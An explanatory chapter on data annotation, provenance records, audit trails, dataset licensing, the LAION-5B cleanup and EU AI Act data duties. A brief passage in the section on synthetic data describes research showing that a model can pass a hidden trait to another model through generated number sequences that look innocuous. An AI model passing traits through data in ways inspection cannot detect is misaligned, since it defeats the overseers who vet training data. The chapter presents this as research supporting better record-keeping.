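Crowd workers can finish written tasks much faster with chatbots. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to summarise the abstracts of research papers. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model, based on recorded keystrokes and a program that distinguishes human from machine-written text. A later experiment, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*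 (2023), put the figure at around 30% for workers given no instructions about language models. Asking workers not to use them and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

Both measurements date from 2023, and chatbots have become far better and more widely used since then, so neither is a good guide to the present rate. Both also come from summarising, a task that especially suits chatbots. Workers who label comments as abusive have less reason to use one, because clicking a label is faster than pasting the comment into another window. The temptation to use a chatbot should be greatest where AI developers pay people to write model answers or long explanations of their ratings, which is also where human work is most expensive.

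Undisclosed chatbot use could still do a lot of damage in the comments project. If 40% of annotators took their answers from the same chatbot, they would form a majority on about 32% of randomly chosen panels of five. Such a panel would seem to contain five independent opinions when it might contain only three, and a manager could mistake the higher agreement for better work.

Recording keystrokes would help catch annotators who use chatbots, but it would also increase surveillance of people who already have little privacy. Paying by the hour would remove the direct reward for speed, though some annotators would then work slowly or use a chatbot and rest. A better starting point is to decide whether chatbots are acceptable for the task. If they are, the platform can run one itself and record which model it used. If they aren't, the platform should say so, explain why, and pay enough for the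 time an honest answer takes.

### Does procedure help or hinder?

There is a good case for tight procedure. Eva, a manager at a Bulgarian contractor, told Miceli and Posada that labelling problems came more from people interpreting the requirements differently than from laziness. In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, agreement rose sharply when annotators received detailed guidelines, which supports her view. Some tasks also leave little room for personal interpretation. A trainer on one platform told workers to "think like a machine" because a self-driving car that mistook a police car for an ordinary one might cause an accident.

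The opposing view is that strict procedures leave out what people know. Cha and colleagues found that practitioners relied on tacit knowledge to improve their data, meaning knowledge that comes from experience and is hard to put into rules. Annotators have it too. An Argentine worker may notice that a supposedly neutral Spanish word means something else in Buenos Aires, but the drop-down menus in most annotation software don't let her add a label. Miceli and Posada argue that strict instructions, backed by poverty and surveillance, make workers obediently apply the client's view.

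I think annotators should apply the platform's definition even when they disagree with it. They also need a way to report, without losing money, that the definition is failing.

In the comments project, this could be a button marked "the rule doesn't fit" with a box for the reason, and using it would pay the same as an ordinary label. If twenty annotators press the button for sarcastic compliments, the project manager has found a gap in the guidelines, and the labels stay consistent in the meantime.

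Who designs the procedure also matters. Cha and colleagues cite earlier research finding that well-organised annotation processes helped contractors and clients more than workers. Annotators who expect only closer supervision from a new procedure have little reason to help it succeed.

### Four remedies

Sambasivan and colleagues want universities to teach data collection, conferences to take datasets as seriously as models, and employers to count data work towards promotion. A few of their interviews suggest that training works. One Indian health project gave its field partners immediate feedback on the quality of the data they recorded, and the quality rose. In a fish-farming project, the team's field notes were so thorough that they included the time of a lunch break, which later helped the team diagnose a fault and save a large part of a rare dataset. But recognition mostly helps people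 with careers in machine learning, because a platform's promotion policy doesn't apply to annotators who work for a contractor.

Contracts can protect annotators if they cover every company in the chain. The platform could require a minimum hourly wage, paid time for reading instructions and asking questions, a right of appeal before anyone is banned, and a rule against using documentation to punish disagreement. It would need to ask annotators whether these terms are being met, since the contractor has an interest in reporting that they are. The terms would raise the contractor's price, and a competitor with lower standards could undercut it, so they depend on clients willing to pay more.

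Worker participation is a good way to find out what the contract should contain, and it need not cost much. Miceli and colleagues paid workshop participants €15 an hour, or €780 for four hours with 13 of Alamo's annotators. Management control was the greater difficulty. Alamo's managers had a say in who attended, repeatedly declined to include a client, and turned down a session for annotators alone. At Action Data, the annotators did get their own session and mainly discussed pay.

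Other projects give workers more control from the start. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), a content moderators' union and PersonalData.IO spent seven months pooling what members knew about the companies in the business, then designed a questionnaire together. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, data workers act as researchers. For *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), Gao, Jungs de Almeida and colleagues held annotation workshops in several languages with journalists and activists who work on gender-related violence. They report that the workshops encouraged dialogue and weakened the usual hierarchy of expertise. Those participants cared about the subject and knew it well. Annotating 20,000 routine comments in workshops would be harder, although a workshop on the first 200 could improve the guidelines for the rest.

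The last remedy is to use fewer people. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with crowd workers on 6,183 tweets and news articles. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average and cost less than $0.003 per label, about a thirtieth of the crowd workers' price. At those rates, the platform's 100,000 judgments would cost under $300 instead of about $9,000. Today's models are much stronger, so there is now a very strong case for using them instead of crowd workers to apply a settled rule to ordinary comments.

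Labeling with a model would also spare people from reading a lot of abuse. But a model that applies a bad rule consistently lacks the experience of someone from the community that the rule misjudges, and the platform would still need people to write the guidelines, check samples and settle disputed cases. There would be fewer of them, so each would have more influence on the dataset. The platform could use part of the $8,700 it saved to pay them by the hour and give them time to object.

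## Provenance records and audit trails

A user asks the platform to delete a comment she wrote last year: "He called me a worthless cow. Please ban him." The comment is now one of the 20,000 in the dataset. Before the team can help her, it has to find out which files contain the comment, who has copied them, and which models engineers have trained on them. Four kinds of record are relevant, and each provides different information.

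| Record | Question | Entry for this comment |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Where did the data come from, who made them, and on what terms may we use them? | "Posted on a public thread on 11 March. The site's terms allow research use." |
| Lineage | What steps turned the source into this dataset? | "Matched the word list, passed the English-only filter, received five votes, took the majority label." |
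| Version history | How does one version differ from another? | "Version 1.2 changes the label from 'abusive' to 'not abusive'." |
| Audit trail | Who did or approved what, when and why? | "9 July: the requirements owner approved the change, because victims' reports already reach moderators another way." |

Authors draw the line between provenance and lineage slightly differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) counts lineage as part of provenance. It observes that lineage was usually enough for a company's own business records. For a model trained on web pages, a list of addresses matters less than whether anyone had the right to copy the pages.

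An audit trail also differs from a datasheet, which describes a dataset at one moment. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which version of the model gave the advice, which data shaped it, and who approved its release. Experiment-tracking tools usually record the technical details, but the approvals are often in email.

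### How a trail works

The trail starts with a permanent number for each comment, which stays the same even if someone changes the comment's label or moves it to another file. Row numbers wouldn't work, because deleting row 50 turns row 51 into row 50. The platform also keeps a private table that links each number to the original comment and its author's account. Without that table, the team would have to search for the woman's comment by its wording, since the dataset contains no names.

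Each version of the dataset then gets a cryptographic hash. This is a checksum, like the one in a Croissant file, designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. SHA-256, a common method, produces a hash of 64 characters. An engineer can write that she trained a model on the file whose hash begins 7c1e, which is much safer than identifying it by a file name like "final_v2_new".

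For every change to the data, the log records the input hash, the code and settings, the output hash, and the person who approved the change. Ojewale and colleagues want approvals and waivers in the same log as the technical events, with the reasons and any conditions. For the comments project, part of the log might look like this.

| Date | Event | Result | Who approved it, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
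| 3 June | Merge the five votes on each comment | Version 1.1, hash 7c1e… | Design owner: the labels passed the re-check |
| 20 June | Train a model on version 1.1 | Queue model 4 | Head of moderation: for queuing only |
| 9 July | Relabel 310 comments in which victims quote insults | Version 1.2, hash e90b… | Requirements owner: these reports reach moderators another way |
| 2 September | Share version 1.2 with a university team | Spanish translations of 2,000 comments | Maintainer: the team signed the research agreement |

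Someone might rewrite an old log entry to hide a mistake. One defence is to store the previous entry's hash in each entry, which lets others detect tampering but doesn't prevent it. If an engineer alters the entry for 20 June, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, dated 9 July, so he has to rewrite every later entry to hide the change. He can still do this if he controls the whole log, so the team should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor.

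Ojewale and colleagues have written a free software library that adds such logging to the usual tools, which they say takes little effort to install. They support the proposal with a proof of concept and imagined scenarios like the one about the bank. It is not yet known whether busy teams would keep filling in the reasons.

### Following one comment

The private table shows that the woman's comment is number 8,412, and the team looks for it everywhere that the log leads.

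The team finds the comment in versions 1.1 and 1.2, deletes it from both and releases version 1.3. The stored copies of the old versions no longer match their hashes, and nobody at the platform can exactly repeat a test that used them. The log can stay intact if it contains comment numbers and no text. The maintainer adds an entry stating that the team removed comment 8,412 at its author's request. A hash of the comment would be a poor substitute for the number, because anyone who guessed the wording of a short comment could check the guess by hashing it.

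The university team is harder to deal with. Its translators kept the comment numbers, so they can find the Spanish version of number 8,412 in seconds. If they had dropped the numbers, somebody would have to read through the translations. Under the research agreement, the platform can insist on deletion, but it has to take the university's word that it happened. If a student gave a copy to a friend in October, the log would not show it.

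Engineers trained queue model 4 on version 1.1. Nobody can delete a comment from a trained model like a row from a table, because training spreads each example's influence over many parameters. The team can instead train a replacement on version 1.3. For a small classifier, this might take an afternoon and could wait until the next scheduled update. The developer of a large language model would be unlikely to repeat months of training to remove one comment. Its audit trail would show little more than that the model had learned from the comment.

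The search also shows that version 1.1 labelled the woman's comment "abusive", along with 309 others that the team later corrected. Queue model 4 was trained on all 310, so it may treat people who report abuse as abusers. The trail can't show that these labels caused any particular decision, and engineers in industry find that kind of tracing hard even with good records. But 310 known errors are a stronger reason to retrain the model than one deletion.

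### What a hash proves

Suppose two annotators quit and the contractor invented the missing votes on 600 comments before delivering the file. If the platform calculates the file's hash on arrival and again a year later, matching hashes prove that nobody has altered the file in between, but not that the votes are real. A digital signature would also prove that the contractor vouched for the file, but a contractor could sign a file with invented votes. To check the votes, the platform needs evidence from outside the file, such as the labelling tool's logs or a conversation with the annotators.

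A hash doesn't show how somebody obtained a file, either. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, as Darapaneni and colleagues recount, an American judge ruled in June 2025 that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that downloading millions of pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claim for $1.5 billion. A bought copy of an electronic book and a pirated one can be identical byte for byte, in which case they have the same hash and only a provenance record can distinguish them.

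Resaving or cropping a photograph changes its cryptographic hash, so comparing these hashes won't find the altered copy, even though a person would recognise it immediately. Perceptual hashes give similar codes to pictures that look similar, so they catch more copies but can also produce some false matches.

### Missing and mistaken licences

Records of where a dataset came from are often missing. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and legal experts, traced 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections back to their creators' documentation and compared the results with the listings on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code (Mahari, Chen et al., 2023). On each site, about 70% of the datasets had no stated licence. The group reduced that share to about 30% by searching the original papers and repositories. Much of the missing information had existed, but people lost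 it when they copied and repackaged the data.

The audit also reports that the sites described licences too permissively in 29%, 27% and 16% of cases respectively. These figures count blanks as too permissive where a dataset's creators had set restrictions. Plainly wrong labels were rarer but still common on Hugging Face. There, 122 of the 432 datasets that the auditors classed as non-commercial or academic-only had labels that allowed commercial use. Contributors had often mistakenly applied the licence for a project's code to its data. Some of the 432 classifications are debatable, because the auditors treated OpenAI's ban on using its models' output to build competitors as a non-commercial licence, and the ban may not bind people who never agreed to it.

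A correct licence can still mislead if the dataset's creator had no right to grant it. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended the audit to 3,916 datasets and also examined the terms of the websites and models that the data came from. Only a quarter of the text datasets had a non-commercial licence. Measured by volume, however, 99.8% of the text was in datasets with a non-commercial restriction from at least one source, often the terms of a company whose model had generated some of the text. One restricted source is enough to count a whole dataset, so the figure includes text that may not itself be restricted. Still, a developer who reads only the dataset's licence will usually miss restrictions from its sources.

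Further losses occur when people build on the data. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application and found that 62.3% included something with no declared licence. One small language model, used by 1,656 applications, has a permissive licence, which lets people do almost anything with it. But nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence, and three have share-alike licences, which require anyone who adapts the material to pass on the same terms. Across chains with a declared licence at every step, share-alike terms reached the application in 4.7% of cases, and permissive terms in 95.1%.

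The contrast is probably less damning than it looks. Many developers choose a permissive licence by habit, so a permissive label can appear at both ends of a chain without anyone having checked. People also dispute whether a trained model has to carry its dataset's licence. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) quotes a representative of Keras, a popular machine learning library, who told users that pre-trained models generally have their own licence and don't inherit the dataset's. The chains are therefore good evidence that information gets lost, but weaker evidence that anyone broke the law.

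They also cover only models whose developers named their training data. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), that is 7.1% of the 1.92 million models on Hugging Face. For the other models, Hugging Face's metadata provides no starting point for tracing a chain.

### LAION-5B

When a dataset is open, outsiders can discover its worst contents. LAION, a nonprofit, published LAION-5B as a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. In December 2023, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* reported that the list included links to images of child sexual abuse. Thiel compared hashes of the images with hashes of known abuse material, and used classifiers and similarity searches to find new candidates, which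 outside parties then checked. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside parties had validated 1,008.

LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024) describes how an old record helped with the cleaning. The picture behind a link can be replaced after a dataset is finished, so LAION had calculated hashes of the original images in early 2023. For the cleaning, child-protection organisations supplied more than 16 million hashes of known abuse images and links, which LAION compared with its own. It removed 2,236 matching links without anyone having to open an image.

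LAION also found a good way for other people to repair their copies of the dataset. Along with the links matched to abuse material, it removed about 65 million samples that its filters flagged as risky. Anyone with an older copy can compare it with the new list and delete the entries that are no longer there. The comparison doesn't reveal which links led to abuse material, because they are mixed in with tens of millions of others.

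LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. The bound covers only material that the child-protection groups already knew about and whose hashes matched. Thiel's search had found images new to those groups, and an exact match could have missed a resaved copy of a known image.

Private datasets collected from the same web pages may well contain the same links, and no outsider can run this check on them. LAION makes that argument in its own defence, but it is right. Openness also had a drawback, because anyone could download the list with those links in it until it was withdrawn. LAION complains that it heard about the findings from a journalist one day before publication. If auditors warn the maintainer first, it has time to take the data down before people read the news and go looking for the links. Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained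 on the original.

### Datasets that outlive their withdrawal

Creators who withdraw a dataset rarely provide a way to repair the work that already depends on it. In April 2019, after critics raised ethical concerns, the creators of two datasets for recognising people took them down. Researchers used the first, DukeMTMC, to test software that tracks people from camera to camera. The second, MS-Celeb-1M, was Microsoft's collection of faces. Peng and colleagues later examined about a fifth of the papers that cited these datasets or their derivatives. In the sampled papers from 2020, the year after the withdrawal, they found 73 uses of DukeMTMC or its derivatives and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives. The full numbers were presumably several times higher.

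Most researchers were using derived datasets, which the withdrawals had not affected. Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) counted 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data, at least 116 of them through a derivative. For MS-Celeb-1M, Peng and colleagues found five derived datasets still online, as well as 20 software repositories with models trained on the faces. Eighteen repositories contained such models under licences that allow commercial use, although Microsoft had restricted the original dataset to non-commercial research.

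Some of these researchers may not have known that anything was wrong. The web address for DukeMTMC stopped working, and the page for MS-Celeb-1M contained only filler text. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed the data "because the research challenge is over". The official copies of both licences disappeared with the data. The DukeMTMC licence survived in the software repositories of some derived datasets, but a conscientious user had to know to look there.

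A better way to withdraw a dataset would be to leave up a permanent page with the reason, the hashes of the withdrawn files and a list of known derivatives. Conference reviewers could then check a paper's data against it. Some people argue for keeping the data as well, because researchers who study a face recognition system may need to see its training data. An archive with restricted access could meet that need, though the people in the pictures might still object.

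The comments project should require anyone who receives the dataset to report derivatives and keep the comment numbers. This would bind only people who sign an agreement, and it would make the data less convenient to use, but the platform would at least know whom to contact.

### Standards for provenance

Records are most useful when other companies' software can read them. Darapaneni and colleagues describe three standards that help with this. PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium, supplies a basic vocabulary of things, activities and the people or organisations responsible. For example, version 1.2 of the comments is a thing, relabelling is the activity that produced it, and version 1.1 is the thing that activity used.

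OpenLineage records provenance automatically. Whenever a program starts or finishes a job, it sends a message naming the datasets it read and wrote, and other software assembles these messages into a map. Darapaneni and colleagues tried this on a heart disease dataset in which a program had filled in six missing values. The map showed that the clean table came from the raw one through that step. Without the map, a doctor using the clean table would have no reason to suspect that six of its values were never observed in a patient.

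The third standard, C2PA, attaches a signed history, including any edits and any use of AI, to a picture or recording. Leica put it into a camera in 2023, and some image generators now add it to their output. A valid history is evidence of where a picture came from, but a missing one is not evidence of anything, because taking a screenshot or uploading the file to most websites removes the history.

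All three depend on everyone in the chain taking part. If the platform's tools send OpenLineage messages but the contractor returns the labels in a spreadsheet, the record will be missing the annotators' work. The contractor would have to pay for new software, but most of the benefit would go to the platform and later users, so the platform should expect to pay some of the cost.

### Proving what a model learned from

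An outsider who distrusts a developer's records might test the model itself. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) describes a method that looks for statistical traces of a dataset in a model, so that the data's owner can tell whether somebody fine-tuned the model on them without permission. The evidence is probabilistic, and a developer may try to disguise the data by paraphrasing them before fine-tuning, which the researchers simulated. They also warn that the technique can expose private information, so they tested it only on public and synthetic data. For example, a tool that helped the woman prove that a model had learned from her comment might also help a stranger discover that she wrote it.

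Cryptography can do better if the developer cooperates. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data that went into it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies this idea to fine-tuning. Roughly, the developer first commits to a dataset by publishing a code much like a hash, then, after training, produces a proof that the finished model resulted from the starting model and the committed data. A regulator could check this without seeing any of the comments. Related methods would let a developer certify a statistic, such as the share of English text, while keeping the examples secret.

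Such proofs take far more computing than the training itself, because the developer has to make every step of the arithmetic checkable. This is a smaller problem for a short round of fine-tuning than for the original training of a large model. However, a proof about fine-tuning doesn't show what data the starting model was trained on. Even a perfect proof that the platform used the file with hash 7c1e would be just as valid if that file contained 600 invented votes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* calls verifying the training "hollow without credible claims about the data".

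### When a model made the data

Synthetic data make provenance records more important. Among the text datasets in the 2024 audit, Longpre and colleagues found that synthetic text had grown from under 0.1% of the volume of encyclopedia text in 2020 to about 10% in 2024. The most common entry for the generating model, in 15% of the synthetic datasets, was ChatGPT with no version given. ChatGPT has run on many different models, so that entry doesn't show which one generated the data.

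Inspecting model-generated data can miss traits that the data will pass on to a model trained on it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model trained on number sequences from another model with the same starting point could acquire that model's preference for owls, though nothing in the numbers referred to owls. An engineer reading the numbers would find nothing to remove, but a record of which model produced them would at least give grounds for suspicion.

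Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, explain why nobody can later reconstruct the source of a synthetic recording if the team stores only the recording. Two different sources can produce exactly the same recording, and no analysis can then determine which one it came from.

Chang and Zhu audited their own company's collection of synthetic Japanese recordings of care workers handing over to the next shift. All 113 recordings had a transcript and a checklist of facts, and the team could say exactly which ones it had used to train and test its models, but not exactly what had generated each one. The generating models were recorded under general labels that providers can redirect to newer versions, many of the software versions were missing, and nobody had numbered the versions of a prompt used for checking. This is one small, private collection. The company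 may sell access to it, but that gives Chang and Zhu a reason to play down such gaps rather than exaggerate them. They add that even complete records would not prove that a recording had caused a model's behaviour. Proving that would require an experiment, such as retraining the model without the recording.

If the comments team uses a language model to turn its 20 disguised insults into 2,000, it should record, for each generated insult, the exact model version, the prompt, the settings, the filter it passed, and the real comment it came from. Someone who wrote one of the 20 original comments may later ask the platform to delete it. About 100 generated insults will have come from that comment, some of them close to its wording, and the team will have to decide whether to delete those too. It won't be able to find them all unless it recorded which comment each one came from.

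## Technical standards and legal duties on data quality

The platform logs its changes and hashes its files because somebody there thought it was worth the trouble. A new head of moderation could stop both at any time. Standards and laws make such practices harder to drop, but some standards and laws are much easier to ignore than others.

| Kind of rule | Example | Who writes it | Who checks | What follows from failure |
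|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | The datasheet questions | Researchers or companies | Readers, if anyone | Readers find a gap |
| Voluntary standard | ISO/IEC 5259-2, on measuring data quality | Experts on a standards committee | The organisation itself, or a customer | The organisation can't honestly claim to conform |
| Certifiable standard | ISO 9001, on quality management | Experts on a standards committee | An independent certification company, for a fee | No certificate, and perhaps no contract |
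| Legal duty | Article 10 of the EU's AI Act | Legislators | The developer, public authorities and sometimes an outside assessor | Orders, fines or removal from the market |

The same document can have more than one of these roles. If the platform writes a voluntary standard into its contract, the contractor has to follow it or face a claim for breach. Templates can also help with legal duties. *TechOps* (2025) offers some for the documentation that the AI Act requires, but a company that completes every template can still break the law if its data are bad.

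### The ISO/IEC 5259 series

ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, publish a series of standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2024) explains the vocabulary and gives examples. It is 19 pages long and costs 132 Swiss francs, whereas the datasheet questions are free to read.

Part 2 contains a model of data quality, ways to measure it and guidance on reporting the results. It became a European standard as *Artificial intelligence* (2025), issued by CEN and CENELEC, European standards bodies that work together on AI. The choice of measure affects the result. If 600 of the 20,000 comments have three votes instead of five, 97% of the comments have all their votes, while 98.8% of the votes are present. A contractor who reports only "98.8% complete" is telling the truth but may still mislead the platform.

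Part 3 sets requirements for setting up, running and continually improving a system for managing data quality. According to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024), it doesn't define a detailed process, methods or metrics, so each organisation adapts the general process to its own work. Part 4 describes that work more concretely, and its scope includes common ways to organise the labelling of training data, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024). CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 5259-1:2025* (2025) also lists Part 5, on governance (how an organisation's leaders oversee data quality), and Part 6, on displaying data quality visually.

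ISO leaves certification to independent companies. TrustThink's *ISO/IEC 5259-1:2024* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of standards, classes Part 1 as not certifiable, which makes sense because a vocabulary has no requirements to meet. Part 3 is a better candidate, since an auditor could compare an organisation's practices with the standard's requirements. But a certificate would be evidence about the organisation's process, not about any particular dataset. Presumably, a contractor aiming for 2% wrong labels and another aiming for 10% could both conform, as long as each managed its work properly. A customer who wants good labels would still have to state an error limit and check a sample.

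### NIST's drafts and health data

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to replace rival templates for dataset documentation with a shared standard. In its *Extended Outline* (2025), NIST asked reviewers which parts of its templates should be required and which only recommended. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), the draft that followed in July 2026, requires very little.

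The draft's basic dataset template has seven fields: identity, intended use, usage rights, composition and provenance, evaluation, maintenance, and governance. Only identity is required, so a document that read "Abusive comments, version 1.2, hash e90b…" could conform. A stricter version, called the default profile, also requires an account of what the dataset contains and how it was built. If the dataset is meant for a particular task, its creators must also report how they tested whether it suits that task. Methods for finding mislabelled items are optional. Information about the annotators and how far they agreed is recommended but not required, so the platform could leave it out and still claim to conform.

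Amironesei and Dunietz explain that "shall" in their draft marks only what a document must contain before anyone can validly claim that it follows the standard, and has no regulatory meaning. They wanted templates flexible enough for every kind of organisation, and anyone can write a stricter profile for a field such as medicine. This flexibility will probably help the template spread, but buyers will have to ask which profile a document follows.

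The advice on how to organise the work is better than the list of required fields. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend starting early, dividing the writing among the people who know the answers, and giving them time, money and credit in performance reviews. The practitioners who left their datasheets half empty had lacked these things. However, a company can ignore this advice and still publish a conforming document.

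The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, criticised the 2025 outline for offering too little guidance on documenting whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The 2026 draft still covers only datasets and models, because NIST considers practices for documenting systems less mature. For the comments project, the draft therefore doesn't cover the score at which a comment enters the queue or what moderators do with the comment. NIST took comments on the draft until 16 September 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026). It plans to submit the final version to an American committee, which may propose it as an international standard. NIST will then be one participant among many, and the text may change considerably.

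The STANDING Together recommendations, published in 2024, cover health data and are also voluntary. They drew on the views of more than 350 people from 58 countries and aim to stop biased data from making medical AI work worse for some patients. There is one set for people who create datasets and another for people who use them. The creators of a collection of skin photographs should report which groups of patients it includes and which are missing. A company that trains a cancer detector on the photographs should then work out which patients its product might fail and test it on them. The creator does most of the work on a datasheet but can't foresee every use, so it is sensible to give the user a share.

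### Article 10, clause by clause

Article 10 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, contains the Act's most detailed data requirements, which apply to high-risk systems. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk areas. Some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is also high-risk. Queuing comments for moderators is not listed as high-risk, so these requirements would not apply to the comments project as planned.

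Suppose, however, that employers start paying the platform to run job applicants' old public comments through the model, and use the results to decide whom to interview. This use is high-risk, so the platform, as the system's provider, would have to meet Article 10. The table paraphrases the current wording, from the European Commission's *Article 10* page, and applies it to the dataset.

| Clause | What the platform must deal with | What it would find |
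|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Design choices | It chose the comments to train a moderation queue, and nobody thought about hiring |
| 2(b) | How it collected the data, their origin, and the original purpose of collecting personal data | People wrote the comments to talk to each other |
| 2(c) | Labelling, cleaning and other preparation | Five votes, majority rule and an English-only filter |
| 2(d) | Assumptions about what the data measure | That rude comments online predict bad behaviour at work |
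| 2(e) | Whether it has enough suitable data | 2,000 abusive comments, but no information about anyone's work |
| 2(f) and (g) | Biases that could harm people or cause unlawful discrimination, and measures against them | Annotators may have marked harmless dialect words as abusive |
| 2(h) | Gaps that prevent compliance, and how to fill them | The filter removed comments that mix English and Spanish |
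| 3 | Relevance, representativeness, errors and completeness | The commenters may differ from the people who apply for these jobs |
| 4 | The setting in which people will use the system | An employer sees "You're dead on Saturday" without the football thread around it |

Paragraph 3, which has the best-known wording, requires data to be relevant to the system's purpose and "sufficiently representative" for it. The data must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". The Act's explanatory *Recital 67*, available from Mishcon de Reya, applies the same standard to the labels.

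The same mistakes are more serious when the model is used to screen job applicants than when it helps moderators. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless comments, a moderator loses a few seconds on each. But an applicant who has written 500 harmless comments would have about five flagged, and an employer might stop reading after the first. Using version 1.1 of the dataset would be worse still, because it labelled 310 comments as abusive for containing insults that victims had quoted. A model trained on it might mark down an applicant for having reported harassment.

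The platform wouldn't necessarily have to start again, because Article 10 lets several datasets meet the standard together. The team could add comments that mix English and Spanish, labeled by people who speak both. If a system isn't trained on data, the article applies only to the data used to test it.

To check whether the model treats some groups unfairly, the platform may need to know applicants' ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, which European law protects especially strictly. The European Union's amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the rules on using such data from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. The platform may use the data to detect and correct bias only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict and record access, keep the data from other parties, and delete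 them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

These conditions protect applicants but make the bias check harder for others to verify. The platform couldn't send the data to its contractor for a second opinion, and an inspector arriving a year later might find only the results. It would therefore need to document its method in enough detail for someone else to repeat the check on new data.

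Article 4a also allows developers and users of AI that isn't high-risk to run such checks, but doesn't require them to. The platform could therefore check its ordinary moderation queue for bias under the same safeguards.

### The paperwork

Article 11 requires technical documentation that shows how a high-risk system complies with the Act. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the contents, which include, where relevant, "datasheets" describing the training data. The datasheets cover where the data came from and how they were obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned. The developer must also explain its main design choices and assumptions, describe changes to the system, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

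This goes much further than a template, because leaving a blank in a datasheet can now break the law. The signatures also bring the platform closer to having named people who answer for the result. But the documentation goes to the authorities, not to the public, so an applicant who lost an interview couldn't look up how the platform had labelled the comments.

Other articles would require the platform to keep its technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market, and to run a quality management system with procedures for collecting, labelling and storing data. The system would also have to log events automatically while in use. The log might show that the system flagged an applicant's comment on 4 March, but the platform would still need its own audit trail to find out who had approved the labels.

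The contractor holds much of this information. Article 25, as amended in 2026, requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and companies that supply tools, services, components or processes for it. The agreement must specify the information and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. A labelling service would seem to count as such a supplier. The platform would then have a legal reason to demand the dated guidelines and the labelling tool's logs, and breaches of this duty are punishable by fines. Suppliers who release tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they supply general-purpose AI models. A company that builds a high-risk system on an openly licensed dataset may therefore have to fill the gaps in its documentation without the creators' help.

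For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider does the first compliance check itself. At present, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor. The platform could therefore declare that its hiring tool complied and start selling it, though national authorities could later demand the documentation and order changes. Companies that break the rules for high-risk systems can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms.

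### Later dates and a missing standard

As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 10 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days before then the amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the hiring tool, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The European Union said the delay was needed because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

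Systems on the market before 2 December 2027 are exempt from Article 10 unless their design changes significantly. If the platform releases its hiring tool the day before that date, Article 10 won't apply to the tool until the platform makes such a change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The missing standards are important because of the legal status of harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow a harmonised standard. But once the EU's *Official Journal* has cited it, those that do follow it benefit from a "presumption of conformity", as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) explains. This means authorities assume that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies that don't follow it have to show by other means that their data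 are good enough.

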